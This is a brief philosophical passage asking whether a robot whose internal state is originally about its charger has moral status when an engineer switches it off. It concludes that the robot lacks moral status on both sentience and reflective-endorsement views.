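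Suppose an engineer permanently switches the robot off when it is halfway to the charger. The robot will never reach its goal, and its state B may have been about the charger without anyone giving it that meaning. This original aboutness would not give the robot moral status on either of two views. If moral status requires sentience, switching the robot off harms it only if it can find things pleasant or unpleasant. Even if aboutness requires consciousness, a robot could be conscious of a blue box without having any such feelings. If reflective endorsement is enough for moral status, the robot still doesn't qualify, because it has never considered whether a charge is worth having.
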